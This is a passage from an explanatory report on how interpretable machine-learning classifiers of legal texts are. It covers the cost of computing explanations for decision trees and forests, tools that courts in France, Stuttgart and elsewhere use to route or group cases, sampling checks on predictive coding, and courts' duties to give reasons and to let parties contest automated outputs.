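Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable, if interpretability means short explanations. Their conclusion depends largely on that definition. A path with unnecessary conditions is still a complete and accurate record of what the program did, and a clerk who repeats its checks will reach the same result. But the path misleads anyone who reads it as a list of what mattered, as a litigant deciding what to contest probably would. Izza and colleagues removed the unnecessary conditions from a whole tree in a fraction of a second, on average, so a supplier could do this before showing a path to anyone.

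Text features complicate the repair because the definition covers every combination of feature values, including ones that no document could have. Suppose a tree first checks for "hipotec" and then for "hipotecario", and assigns contract law only if it finds both. Any text with the longer string contains the shorter one, so the first condition adds nothing. The formal method would keep it anyway, because it allows for an impossible text that contains "hipotecario" but not "hipotec". For a model with thousands of overlapping fragments, formally minimal reasons could therefore be longer than necessary.

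### How hard it is to compute a reason

A document can have several minimal reasons. The Ruiz judgment, which the three-question tree at the start classified as contract law, has two. The first, which matches its path through the tree, is that "mortgage" and "contract" each occur more than once. The second is that "contract" occurs more than once and "divorce" does not occur. This second reason guarantees the same answer, even though it leaves out "mortgage" and uses a question that the judgment never reached.

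People usually want the shortest reason, and finding it can take a computer a very long time. Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The problems called "hard" below have no polynomial-time method unless some widely believed conjectures are false. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) showed that finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a single decision tree. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of analysis to forests and other combined models in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*.

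| Task | One tree | Many trees voting | One linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a reason is sufficient | easy | hard | easy |
| Find the smallest change that flips the answer | easy | hard | easy |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | hard | harder still | easy |
| Compute exact SHAP values | easy | hard | hard |

For a single tree, only finding the shortest reason is hard. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that a simple polynomial-time method finds a minimal reason, meaning one with no unnecessary parts. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that when a reason has to hold for only a set share of possible inputs, it is still hard even to approximate the length of the shortest one.

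Forests are at least as hard as linear models in every row of the table, which counts against the Vigo group's view that a linear SVM is harder to interpret than a forest. However, the table measures work for a computer, and a linear model with 30,000 weights is also hard for a person to read.

Bassan and colleagues also found that the difficulty of computing reasons depends more on the number of trees than on their size. This is easy with a few trees, even large ones, but hard with many trees, even tiny ones. So a supplier can make reasons easy to compute by cutting a 2,000-tree forest to five trees, but not by only shortening the trees.

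This kind of hardness applies to the worst case, and ordinary cases can be much quicker. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, proved that even checking whether a reason is minimal is hard for a forest, but they also built a program that finds minimal reasons. It translates the forest into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for any input that keeps the chosen values but gets a different answer. If no such input exists, the reason is sufficient, and the program tries dropping another feature.

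Their small example has three trees that predict heart disease. For a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, two of the three trees vote "yes". Blocked arteries and chest pain form a minimal reason. With those two fixed, the same two trees vote "yes" whatever the patient's circulation or weight. The path through the first tree consists of exactly these two conditions, but it guarantees only that tree's vote. The reason holds for the whole forest because the third tree also votes "yes" when the two conditions are fixed, even though it also tests circulation.

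On all but three of 32 public data sets, the program needed less than a second per case on average. Those forests had 100 trees of three to eight levels and at most 64 features. A legal forest with 2,000 deeper trees and 30,000 features is much larger, and its many categories could also slow the program, since the program's slowest cases came from data sets with many classes. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* offers a faster alternative, a reason that guarantees the answer separately in each of more than half the trees. Such a reason can include conditions that the forest as a whole doesn't need.

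### What other methods recover from a forest

Feature importance, the crudest summary, ranks features by how much they contributed across all the trees, for instance by how well the questions about them separated the categories. A list headed by "hipotecario" may help a developer, but it doesn't explain how any particular judgment was classified, and it leaves out the thresholds and whether each feature counts for or against a category. It can also overrate features with many possible thresholds, because standard tree training tends to prefer them. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who present such a ranking as a transparent rationale, while the people who have to decide want to know how the prediction would change if something else changed.

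SHAP values do concern one document. They divide the model's output among the features by a formula from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the document's values and the others vary, and let $n$ be the number of features. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

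$\phi_i$ is the average change from adding feature $i$, over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a model outputs 1 (contract law) if both "loan" and "clause" occur and 0 otherwise, and each word occurs independently in half of all judgments. The average output is 1/4. Fixing one word as present raises it to 1/2, and fixing both raises it to 1. Each word adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so each gets 3/8. The shares add up to the rise from 1/4 to 1. But a reader who sees only these two shares can't tell that the model requires both words, and that removing either would change the output to 0.

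Whether exact SHAP values are practical for a forest depends on how it combines its trees. The hardness result of Bassan and colleagues applies to forests whose trees vote. The popular scikit-learn library averages the trees' probabilities instead, as Izza and Marques-Silva note. A feature's SHAP value for such a forest is the average of its SHAP values for the individual trees, which are easy to compute. The calculation usually assumes that features vary independently, which is false for "hipotec" and "hipotecario". Credit for one mention of a mortgage is likely to be spread over dozens of fragments.

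Rules extracted from a forest still contain thresholds. Hatwell and colleagues build short rules for single cases, but these rules come with a success rate on past data rather than a guarantee, and they leave out the trees that voted the other way. Other methods produce one set of rules for the whole forest. inTrees, for example, collects the paths from all the trees, removes unneeded conditions and arranges the best rules in a list. The first rule that fits a document decides its category.

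The most familiar way to make a random forest readable is to substitute a single tree for it. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of replacing a forest with something readable, including substitute trees, rule sets and a linear model. They used 67 public data sets and 11 kinds of simulated data in which they knew which features mattered. Most of the methods had size limits, often a requirement that each ending of a tree cover at least a tenth of the training cases.

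No method was best on every measure. inTrees matched the forest's answers best on average across the 39 public classification data sets, but it matched them poorly in the two simulations with ten categories. Another method, which picks the forest's most typical tree, reproduced the forest's choice of features best in the classification simulations, but its trees contained 25 to 76 questions and often used features that were pure noise. A third method builds a new tree to resemble the forest, and its trees contained two to five questions. Because the main comparison ranks the methods, it doesn't show how often a given substitute disagreed with its forest.

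One of the simulations shows that fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. The category depended on a combination of two features, and a method called RuleFit came closest to the forest's answers while using a rather different set of features. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement with a forest's predictions is not enough to explain it. Their data sets had at most 440 features, many of them measurements with clear names, so a forest trained on legal texts would probably be harder to condense.

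### Small trees and rule lists

If forests are hard to condense, a developer could train a small model from the start. Finding the smallest accurate tree is also hard, but newer programs such as GOSDT (generalized and scalable optimal sparse decision trees) search for trees that balance accuracy against size and can prove the result is the best possible.

Even small trees can have paths with redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues examined a published tree that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It has only four questions and five endings, but three of its five paths include redundant conditions. For a 20-year-old with two prior offenses and no juvenile crimes, the tree predicts a new arrest. The path lists the absence of juvenile crimes among the conditions, as if a clean juvenile record counted against the defendant, but two priors and an age of 25 or under are enough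 for the prediction. A judge could work this out from the full tree in a minute or two, but could be badly misled by seeing only the path.

A rule list is a set of if-then rules in a fixed order, such as "if 'heir' occurs, inheritance law; otherwise, if 'divorce' occurs, family law; otherwise, contract law". Each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed, so the last line of a long list is harder to understand than it looks. Lipton warns about such "unwieldy rule lists".

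This problem is inherent in keyword models. Suppose a judgment belongs to family law if it contains any of ten words, such as "divorce", "custody" or "spouse". Izza and colleagues prove that every accurate tree for a rule like this has a path with ten conditions, whatever order it checks the words in. Nine of those conditions record absent words, although the one word that is present would be enough to classify the judgment.

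Most of this research measures properties of models rather than testing how small a model must be for a lawyer to follow it. Mairhöfer and colleagues counted questions, conditions and weights as a stand-in for interpretability. Izza and colleagues argue from the limits of human cognition, but their experiments on trees included no human readers. Bassan and colleagues explicitly distinguish their computational measure from human understanding. Lipton accepts that the "reasonable" time for working through a model is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human thought leave only a few orders of magnitude open to dispute. On that view, a person could follow a model with eight questions but not one with 30,000, though the evidence doesn't settle whether 30 or 100 would be too many.

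### Transparent by construction, or a black box?

Some specialists consider random forests transparent because the individual trees are. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025), which assesses methods for linking crimes to the same offender, rates forests "adequately Explainable" and "adequately Transparent". A single tree is intuitive, a user can look at a representative tree, and third parties can reproduce the method with standard software. However, the paper also acknowledges that studying a selection of the important trees can be slow and inaccurate.

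Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, was harsher, calling them "A+ predictors" but giving them an F for interpretability, as quoted in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025). *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) accepts the path through a tree as its explanation, but says that forests need post hoc explanations because interpretability deteriorates as the number of trees grows. Software can make forests easier to explore, for instance by grouping similar trees, as in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), but the user then sees the groups and not the trees' votes on a particular judgment.

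The two sides disagree partly because they have different people in mind. An expert with a computer can rerun every tree in a forest, check each vote and test what happens when a word changes. This makes auditing possible, which is an advantage over a product whose workings are secret. A litigant or a judge can't do any of this by hand and needs a second program to get a short explanation of the result, so a large forest doesn't meet the definition of an interpretable model. Under Rudin's broader definition of a black box, a forest of 2,000 trees remains one even after its supplier publishes it, because it is too complicated to comprehend.

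Users of a large forest can still fairly complain if its supplier withholds information they could read, such as the vote count, the thresholds that affected the result, and a reason that someone has checked against the whole forest.

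## Which legal text classifiers are in use, and what are their users shown?

To test the claim that suppliers hide interpretable models, an outsider needs to know which model each working system uses and what its users see. Courts that describe their classifiers tend to report what users see, at least roughly, but not which model is used.

### The French routing tool

In a civil appeal to the Cour de cassation, the appellant's lawyer files a brief with the grounds for overturning the lower court's decision, and the court must decide which chamber should hear the case. Until 2020, lawyers and judges in the court's documentation service read each brief and gave it a subject code, according to the court's report on its own use of AI (Cour de cassation, 2025). The service has a separate office for each chamber, staffed by specialists in that chamber's law, but the offices took turns handling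 the unsorted briefs. Each chamber had 30 to 50 codes, so whoever was on duty had to know nearly 200, most of them outside their own field.

In 2020 a data scientist on the court's staff worked with the service's judges to build a classifier that proposes the chamber. Building it took two months, and connecting it to the court's case-management system took a year.

The court had unusually good training data. Lawyers draft these briefs to precise standards, so the program can find the relevant parts of the text, and staff had been recording their routing decisions for 15 years. According to Vie publique's *La Cour de cassation à l'épreuve du numérique et de l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), the court trained the program on the grounds of appeal from about 100,000 briefs. On briefs from 2020 that the court had kept out of the training data, the program picked the right chamber 87% of the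 time. The court has since kept improving it by comparing its proposals with the staff's decisions, and in 2025 reported a success rate of more than 90%.

This result is more useful than the similar figure that Şulea and colleagues obtained from the same court's published rulings, because the program reads the brief before any judge has written about the case. But the program has fewer options, because all criminal appeals go to one chamber, which leaves five to choose from.

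Each office now receives a list of the briefs the program has assigned to its chamber. The lawyers there correct the mistakes and give each brief one of more than 900 codes from a newer, much more detailed list. Judges in the chamber then check their work. Routing still takes 25% to 40% of the working time of 12 lawyers, equivalent to three to five full-time posts.

The error rate probably explains part of that. In a list of 100 briefs, about ten belong elsewhere, and the lawyer doesn't know which ten, so the lawyer has to read all 100, at least far enough to recognise the subject. Showing a decision path for each brief would save time only if the wrong answers came with visibly odd reasons. A confidence score might help more. If nearly all the errors were among the 20 least certain briefs, the lawyer could skim the other 80. The court already does something similar with the program that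 removes names and other identifying details from decisions before publication. A second algorithm flags doubtful results for a person to reread. The court describes no such flag for routing, and no display of reasons.

The court's descriptions of the routing tool do not name the type of model. The court calls it "frugal", meaning it needs little computing power, which would fit a linear model or a forest of decision trees. But the court also says that its data suited "fine tuning", which usually means adapting a neural network that has already been trained. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the tool contains an interpretable model. The descriptions also omit error rates for each chamber, which lawyers could use to see which kinds of case tend to be sent to the wrong one.

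A wrong proposal does a litigant little harm if staff catch it. The court considered removing or reducing this human check and, under its ethical criteria, gave the idea its highest rating for compatibility with fundamental rights. The obstacle it identified was practical, because too few examples are labelled with the 900 codes and staff would need a lot of time to label more. Even if all 100,000 training briefs had such a code, there would be only about 110 examples per code on average, and far fewer for rare codes.

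The court also argues that developing tools in-house helps guarantee that they are reliable and transparent. That is true for the court itself, which can inspect the model without a vendor's permission, but an appellant benefits only if the court publishes what it knows about the model.

### What judges see in Stuttgart

The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart gives its judges more to check. Its system, OLGA (from the German for "Higher Regional Court Assistant"), sorts appeals from the Dieselgate scandal, in which car makers were accused of installing software that reduced emissions only during official tests. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes how the court developed OLGA with the state's justice ministry and IBM from 2022.

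In 2023, four specialised panels of judges had more than 13,000 diesel appeals pending. The state parliament of Baden-Württemberg recorded more than 3,000 for each panel, far above the normal load. The law firms work from templates, so the files are repetitive, but the facts that distinguish one case from another can be anywhere in documents of 180 pages or more.

OLGA reads the lower court's judgment and both sides' appeal documents and extracts facts such as the type of car and engine, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. It then assigns the appeal to a group of similar cases. The judges chose which facts it extracts and defined the groups from their own case law. They can filter the results, for instance to schedule all the cases with the same engine and law firm for one day. For appeals that the judges intend to dismiss without a hearing, OLGA fills in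 a template decision with details such as the purchase price and mileage.

A judge can open each extracted fact and see where it appears in the document. If OLGA finds contradictory values, the judge chooses the group.

This design makes the type of model much less important to the judge. The extraction step may well be a black box. The Cour de cassation describes OLGA as a combination of language processing and machine learning, and Spoenle does not name the algorithm either. But a judge who sees "emissions standard: Euro 5" with a link to the page can check it in seconds without knowing anything about machine learning, and the judges set the criteria for the groups. However, the link only shows where OLGA found a value, so a judge who follows it could still miss a conflicting value that OLGA overlooked 100 pages later.

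The design also helped when the law changed. In June 2023, following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that buyers could claim compensation of 5% to 15% of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. But a buyer gets nothing if the car's remaining value plus the benefit from the kilometres driven exceeds the price. Suppose a buyer paid €30,000 and the benefit from driving is worth €14,000. If the car could still be sold for €17,000, the total is €31,000 and no damage remains. If it could be sold for only €13,000, the total is €27,000 and the buyer is €3,000 short.

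The Stuttgart judges decided which additional facts they needed, asked the parties for any that were missing and gave OLGA the formulas. A party can check the result with a calculator. A classifier trained on past outcomes would have learned the old law, and the court would have had to collect decisions under the new law before retraining it.

Fewer than 5,000 of the more than 28,000 diesel appeals filed were left in the autumn of 2025. Spoenle attributes part of the drop to OLGA, which is plausible, but there is no comparison with a court that worked without it, and diesel litigation was already declining by then. Spoenle's description of OLGA does not give the rate at which it extracts wrong values, which a judge would most need to know when deciding how many links to open.

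### Other courts

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public database of digital tools in justice systems. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Fourteen of the new tools deal at least partly with triage, allocation and workflow. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), a copy of the database from February 2026, lists 43 tools in that category and four that predict the outcome of litigation.

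These figures cannot show how common hidden interpretable models are. Each entry lists the tool's name, a short description, the year, the stage of development, the country and the intended users, but not the type of model, who checks the output or what that person sees. Many of the tools aren't classifiers. For example, a Polish system assigns cases to judges at random to prevent interference, and Spain's LexNET extracts names and other details from filed documents to fill in the form that determines where each document goes. CEPEJ found that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on what these tools achieve, so even their operators may not know how well they work.

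Some better-known systems have higher stakes than routing. The Cour de cassation reports that Brazil's Supreme Court has used VICTOR since 2017 to identify appeals with "general repercussion", meaning that the issue matters beyond the two parties. The Brazilian court uses this test to filter appeals, so an uncorrected wrong label could deny a litigant a hearing, whereas in Paris it only sends a brief to the wrong office. The French court's one-sentence summary of VICTOR gives its purpose, but not its model or who checks it.

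Frauke is used in Frankfurt for air passengers' claims over delayed and cancelled flights. It suggests relevant case law and wording for judgments, so it is mainly a drafting tool, though Spoenle groups it with OLGA as a response to mass litigation.

Colombia's PretorIA, which the Constitutional Court uses for claims about fundamental rights, is closer to a classifier. It reportedly checks 2,700 decisions against 13 criteria in five seconds and is right 95% of the time. Such figures warrant caution. PretorIA was adapted from Prometea, a system used by prosecutors in Buenos Aires that is supposed to remove 99% of typing errors from decisions. The Cour de cassation traced the 99% figure to the director of a university innovation laboratory and found no scientific publication to support it.

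### Black boxes that lawyers use anyway

Lawyers have used classifiers for longer, and on far more documents, in predictive coding. Ankura, a consultancy that sells predictive coding software, had run more than 500 million documents through its platform in over 130 legal matters in three years, according to *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*. Ankura staff wrote the paper with a lawyer from the firm Cleary Gottlieb.

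This field also provides the clearest known example of what González-González and colleagues complain about. Ankura's researchers used logistic regression in their experiments because it had worked very well on legal documents in their earlier studies. Logistic regression is a linear model, and Guidotti and colleagues accept linear models as interpretable. Like the linear SVM, it adds up weighted word frequencies, but it then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Yet lawyers call predictive coding a black box. If Ankura's product works the same way as its experiments, its users were shown only the score, although Ankura could have shown them every weight in the model.

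Showing users the weights would not have helped much, because the model in these experiments had 20,000 of them. Chhatwal and Keeling also suggest that much of the problem is that many lawyers do not understand how such programs are built or how they rank documents. So users experience this linear model as a black box, but its size and their lack of training explain that at least as much as the supplier's choices do. This example also covers only one supplier, so it is weak evidence about "most" classifiers.

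The courts accepted predictive coding despite its opacity. The first published American decision to approve it was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, a sex discrimination case in New York with about three million emails to search. The parties had agreed in principle to use the software but disagreed about the procedure. Judge Andrew Peck repeated in his decision what he had written earlier, that he would care less about the science inside a vendor's black box than about its recall and precision. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant.

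Under the procedure Peck approved, lawyers would train the program in several rounds and then read a random sample of about 2,400 documents it had rejected. The defendant also agreed to show the other side the training documents, including those its own lawyers had marked irrelevant, unless they were legally privileged. Peck said this openness made the procedure easier to approve. He valued disclosure of the training process and a test of the results, neither of which requires anyone to explain the model.

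The English High Court followed in 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, another case with about three million documents. Both sides wanted to use predictive coding, and the judge listed ten reasons for allowing it. They included experience abroad, the lack of any evidence that the software was less accurate than human reviewers or keyword searches, the cost of having people read everything, and enough time before the trial to try another method if this one failed. The court relied on results from elsewhere and on the parties' agreement because nobody had yet searched the documents in this case. None of the ten reasons depended on knowing why the program would mark a particular document.

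### How the sampling check works

Suppose a company has one million documents. Its classifier marks 100,000 as relevant, and the lawyers produce them (hand them over to the other side). A sample shows that 80% of these are relevant, so the precision is 80%. The lawyers then read a random sample of the other 900,000 documents and find that 1% are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
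| Produced | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Left out | 9,000 | 891,000 | 900,000 |

$$\text{recall} = \frac{80{,}000}{80{,}000 + 9{,}000} \approx 90\%$$

The reliability of this result depends on the size of the second sample. If it contains 2,400 documents, 1% is 24 documents, and chance could easily have made that number higher or lower. The true share of relevant documents among those left out could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.5%, which means 5,400 to 13,500 missed documents and a recall of 86% to 94%. Ankura's paper describes a lower target as typical, with the cut-off set to find 75% of the relevant documents.

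The check treats all documents as equally important, so recall is still 90% even if one of the 9,000 missed documents is the email that would decide the case. The check is also poor at detecting systematic gaps. Suppose 500 relevant emails discuss a secret side agreement in slang that never appeared in the training documents, and the classifier misses them all. This lowers recall by only about half a percentage point, and a sample of 2,400 would contain one or two of these emails on average. Reviewers who saw them among the 24 misses might not notice that they had anything in common.

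Mistakes about relevance are even harder to detect. If the lawyers took too narrow a view of relevance when they marked the training documents, they will probably apply the same view to the sample, and the recall will look fine. If the other side can see the training documents, as in *Da Silva Moore*, it has a chance to object.

An explanation for each produced document would not fill these gaps, because the missing documents were not produced. A list of the highest-weighted words might help more, because a lawyer who knew about the side agreement could notice that none of its slang was on the list.

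### Pointing lawyers to the passage

When a classifier marks a document as relevant, the lawyers reading it usually want to know which part is relevant. Chhatwal and Keeling tested whether a classifier could find the relevant part, using 688,294 documents from a real case that had ended. Lawyers had marked 41,739 of them as relevant and recorded the passage that made each one relevant. These passages averaged 52 words.

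The researchers trained a model on whole documents in the usual way. They then cut each relevant document into overlapping passages of 50 words, about 39 per document, and had the same model score each passage as if it were a document. They trained a second model on the lawyers' passages. The highest-scoring passage counted as correct if it overlapped the lawyer's passage at all.

Ankura's researchers later ran similar tests on the same data with a stricter rule, counting a match only if the overlap was more than half of the shorter passage. The table shows how often the 50-word passages matched the lawyer's choice.

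| Test | Best passage matches | One of the best five matches |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on documents, any overlap | 44% | 75% |
| Model trained on passages, any overlap | 48% | 79% |
| Model trained on documents, more than half overlaps | 33% | 67% |

These results are well above chance. A 52-word passage touches about four of the 39 overlapping passages in a typical document, so a random pick would succeed roughly one time in ten under the loose rule. But the test was easier than real work because the researchers kept only the 23,791 documents whose recorded passage had 10 to 250 words and could be found exactly in the text. This excluded cases where the lawyer's reason was a comment, and other documents whose relevance may have been harder to identify.

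Training on passages helped only slightly at this length and made the results worse with 200-word passages. It also requires lawyers to highlight a passage in every relevant training document, which the later paper acknowledges is rarely practical.

That paper compared three ways of scoring a passage. One scores the passage by itself, as before. Another deletes the passage and measures how far the document's score falls. The third adds up the contributions of the passage's keywords, using only the 100 highest-weighted of 20,000 words. The first two methods each ranked the lawyer's passage first in about 33% of the documents the model had marked relevant, and the keyword method did so in 16%. The first two often succeeded on different documents, but combining all three methods raised the result only to 34%.

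The researchers conclude that for at least a third of the relevant documents, reviewers would need to read only 50 words. In practice, the reviewers would not know which third. If the passage they see is irrelevant, the classifier may have misjudged the document or only picked the wrong passage, and they have to read the rest to find out. They can stop at a relevant passage, because one is enough to make a document relevant. So the method can speed up confirming that documents are relevant but is much less useful for rejecting them.

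These tests measure whether the classifier picks the same passage as a lawyer, which is a form of plausibility. The deletion method comes closer to testing faithfulness, since it measures how much the model's score depends on the passage. Both papers claim that such explanations give lawyers "greater confidence" in the results, but neither experiment surveyed lawyers about their confidence.

The researchers trained a model to find emails about protecting manatees among the published emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. The model missed one relevant email chain, scoring it 34.82 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50. A passage in the chain objecting to a speedboat race in manatee habitat scored 86.95 by itself, but the rest of the chain scored only 2.92 without it. The conversation had moved on to administrative matters, and that text lowered the score of the whole chain.

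Scoring passages separately could therefore recover some of the 9,000 missed documents in the earlier example. The researchers say they saw similar cases in confidential legal matters, but they do not report how many missed documents the method recovers or how many irrelevant ones it retrieves. The number of irrelevant documents could be large, because with 39 passages per document, the classifier would have to score about 35 million passages from 900,000 rejected documents, and it could wrongly flag any irrelevant passage.

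### Checking an LLM's review

Lawyers can apply the same sampling check to an LLM, because it requires only the LLM's answers and people to read the samples. To prepare the LLM, lawyers write an instruction that describes what counts as relevant, rather than marking thousands of training documents. They try the instruction on some documents and rewrite it where the answers are wrong. They then need new documents for the final test, because they have adjusted the instruction to fit the first ones. The recall they measure applies only to that instruction and that version of the model, so they need another sample if the supplier updates the model during the review.

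An LLM can also write a reason for every document, including those it rejects, which the passage methods did not do in these experiments. If the lawyers find 24 relevant documents in the sample of rejected ones, they can read the LLM's reasons for rejecting them and may spot a common misunderstanding, such as the slang in the side agreement. But a reviewer who reads a persuasive reason for rejecting a relevant email may agree with it, which lowers the count of missed documents and makes recall look better than it is. Reviewers should therefore mark each document before they see the LLM's reason.

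## Why does it matter to a court how a classifier reached its answer?

The courts that approved predictive coding judged it by its results rather than by how it worked. A court that decides a case owes the parties more than a good success rate. How much more depends on the tool, so this section tests each argument on two tools. One is the Cour de cassation's routing tool, which proposes a chamber for each new appeal. The other is a hypothetical tool that reads an appeal and shows the judge a prediction such as "82% likely to fail" before the judge has opened the file.

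### The duty to give reasons

European judges must give reasons for their decisions. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, trace this duty to the European Convention on Human Rights and compare it with the duty of administrators, who must state all the facts and legal grounds behind a decision. Judges must also answer the parties' arguments. Reasons let the recipient understand the decision and act on it, and let another authority check whether it was lawful.

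An interpretable model doesn't satisfy this duty to give reasons. The three-question decision tree that classified the Ruiz judgment can show that "mortgage" and "contract" each occur more than once, but that is not a rule of law and doesn't answer Ms Ruiz's argument that the contract is unfair. Bibal and colleagues note that machine-learning programs do not work directly with legal grounds and arguments. The judge therefore has to write the reasons, no matter how transparent the tool is.

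Opacity causes a different problem. Suppose the judge sees a prediction that an appeal is 82% likely to fail, reads the file with that figure in mind, and dismisses the appeal in a judgment that answers every argument. If the figure decided the outcome of a close case, the judgment leaves out part of the reason for the result. The judge could add only that a program predicted the appeal would fail, and nobody in the courtroom could explain how the program reached that prediction.

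The duty hardly applies to the routing tool, since sending a brief to the commercial chamber doesn't decide the appeal. Allocation can still matter to the parties. Germany's constitution gives everyone a right to their "lawful judge", and German courts distribute cases under a plan fixed in advance so that nobody can pick a judge for a case. A classifier that only makes suggestions to staff who apply the plan doesn't threaten that right. If its answer were final, it would replace a written rule with thousands of word counts that no party could have read beforehand.

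### Contesting the answer

A litigant who wants to challenge a program's output needs to know what produced it. The best-known American ruling on this issue is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The trial court received a COMPAS report that rated his risk of reoffending as high, and it sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that sells COMPAS kept its method secret.

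The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that the scores came from his own answers and from public records, so he could check the inputs, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to state the other factors that support the sentence. Each report must also carry a written warning that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool may overrate the risk of minority defendants.

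Checking inputs protects against errors in a criminal record, but it doesn't help a defendant who thinks a correct fact counted for too much. It helps even less with a text classifier, because the litigant already has the text and lacks only the weights or thresholds. The warning is also of limited help, because a judge who learns that a score may be too high for some defendants cannot tell whether it is too high for this one.

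The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

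Bibal and colleagues ranked legal duties to explain by how much they demand: the main features behind a decision, all the features, the way the features combined, or the whole model. They treat disclosing the whole model as the strongest demand, which only an interpretable model can meet. *Dun & Bradstreet* upsets this ranking, since a supplier who published only a forest of 2,000 trees would probably not meet its standard. The Vigo program's sentence would probably also fall short, because it names terms but not the change that would have altered the answer. "With one mention of 'contract' instead of three, the answer would have been property law" comes much closer.

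The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The Court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. An outcome tool that judges nearly always followed might therefore qualify, but a routing proposal that staff check would not. EU countries may also restrict the right to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

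Spain's Supreme Court ruled on a program that fits the complaint of González-González and colleagues much more closely. BOSCO is government software that decides whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. It applies fixed rules from regulations, on matters such as income and family size, and does not learn from data. Someone with the code could follow its steps, but the government kept the code secret. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, suspected that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified, and asked for the code. Lower courts rejected the request on grounds of intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

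Disclosure works unusually well for BOSCO because an expert can compare each line of code with the regulation it is supposed to apply. For a trained text classifier, the equivalent files are a training script and a large table of numbers, and no regulation specifies how often "hipotecario" should occur in a property judgment. Disclosure is therefore most useful where the hidden model is interpretable, which supports the complaint about hiding such models. However, BOSCO is a single program and does not classify texts.

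### Appeal and independence

Andrzej Porębski, a legal scholar in Kraków, argues that the main purpose of written reasons is to let other courts assess the decision. In *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, he concludes that courts should generally not apply the law with systems that show only inputs and outputs.

An appeal court can review the influence of an outcome tool only if it knows that the judge consulted one. Publishing the tool's decision tree would not help if the judgment never mentions the tool. Nolet de Brauwere (2026), a senior advocate general at Belgium's Court of Cassation, treats it as unsettled how far judges and lawyers must disclose their use of AI in his address to the court, *Science sans conscience n'est que ruine de l'âme*. An appeal is also less useful if the higher court sees the same figure from the same tool, because a second opinion that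 starts from "82% likely to fail" is not very independent of the first. These concerns don't apply to routing, because a chamber that receives the wrong file can pass it on.

A court's independence depends partly on who sets a classifier's criteria. If someone working for a vendor or a ministry chooses the categories, training cases and cut-offs, those choices can shape many judgments at once. The Council of Europe's advisory board on AI in justice lists as a risk that judges may take less responsibility for decisions when they use AI that nobody can explain. CEPEJ's *Réflexions de l'AIAB sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle dans les systèmes judiciaires* (2025) recommends explainable models and open evaluations before a court adopts a tool, and calls it delicate to use suppliers outside the EU when their systems involve black boxes or trade secrets.

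The board doesn't explain how opacity would weaken responsibility, but one way is easy to imagine. A judge who departs from an unexplained figure of 82% has nothing specific to disagree with, so the departure can look arbitrary and following the figure feels safer. If the tool shows that it counted three references to a missed deadline, the judge can answer that the other side caused the delay.

Transparency does not address some other threats. Nolet de Brauwere worries that foreign suppliers could cut courts off, and points to American sanctions that disrupted the email and payment services of judges at the International Criminal Court. A court is safer if it runs the tool on its own computers, whatever model it uses.

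### Right answers on the wrong grounds

The arguments so far apply mainly to the outcome tool. Detecting errors matters for both tools, because a high success rate can hide a classifier's failure to learn part of what it should have.

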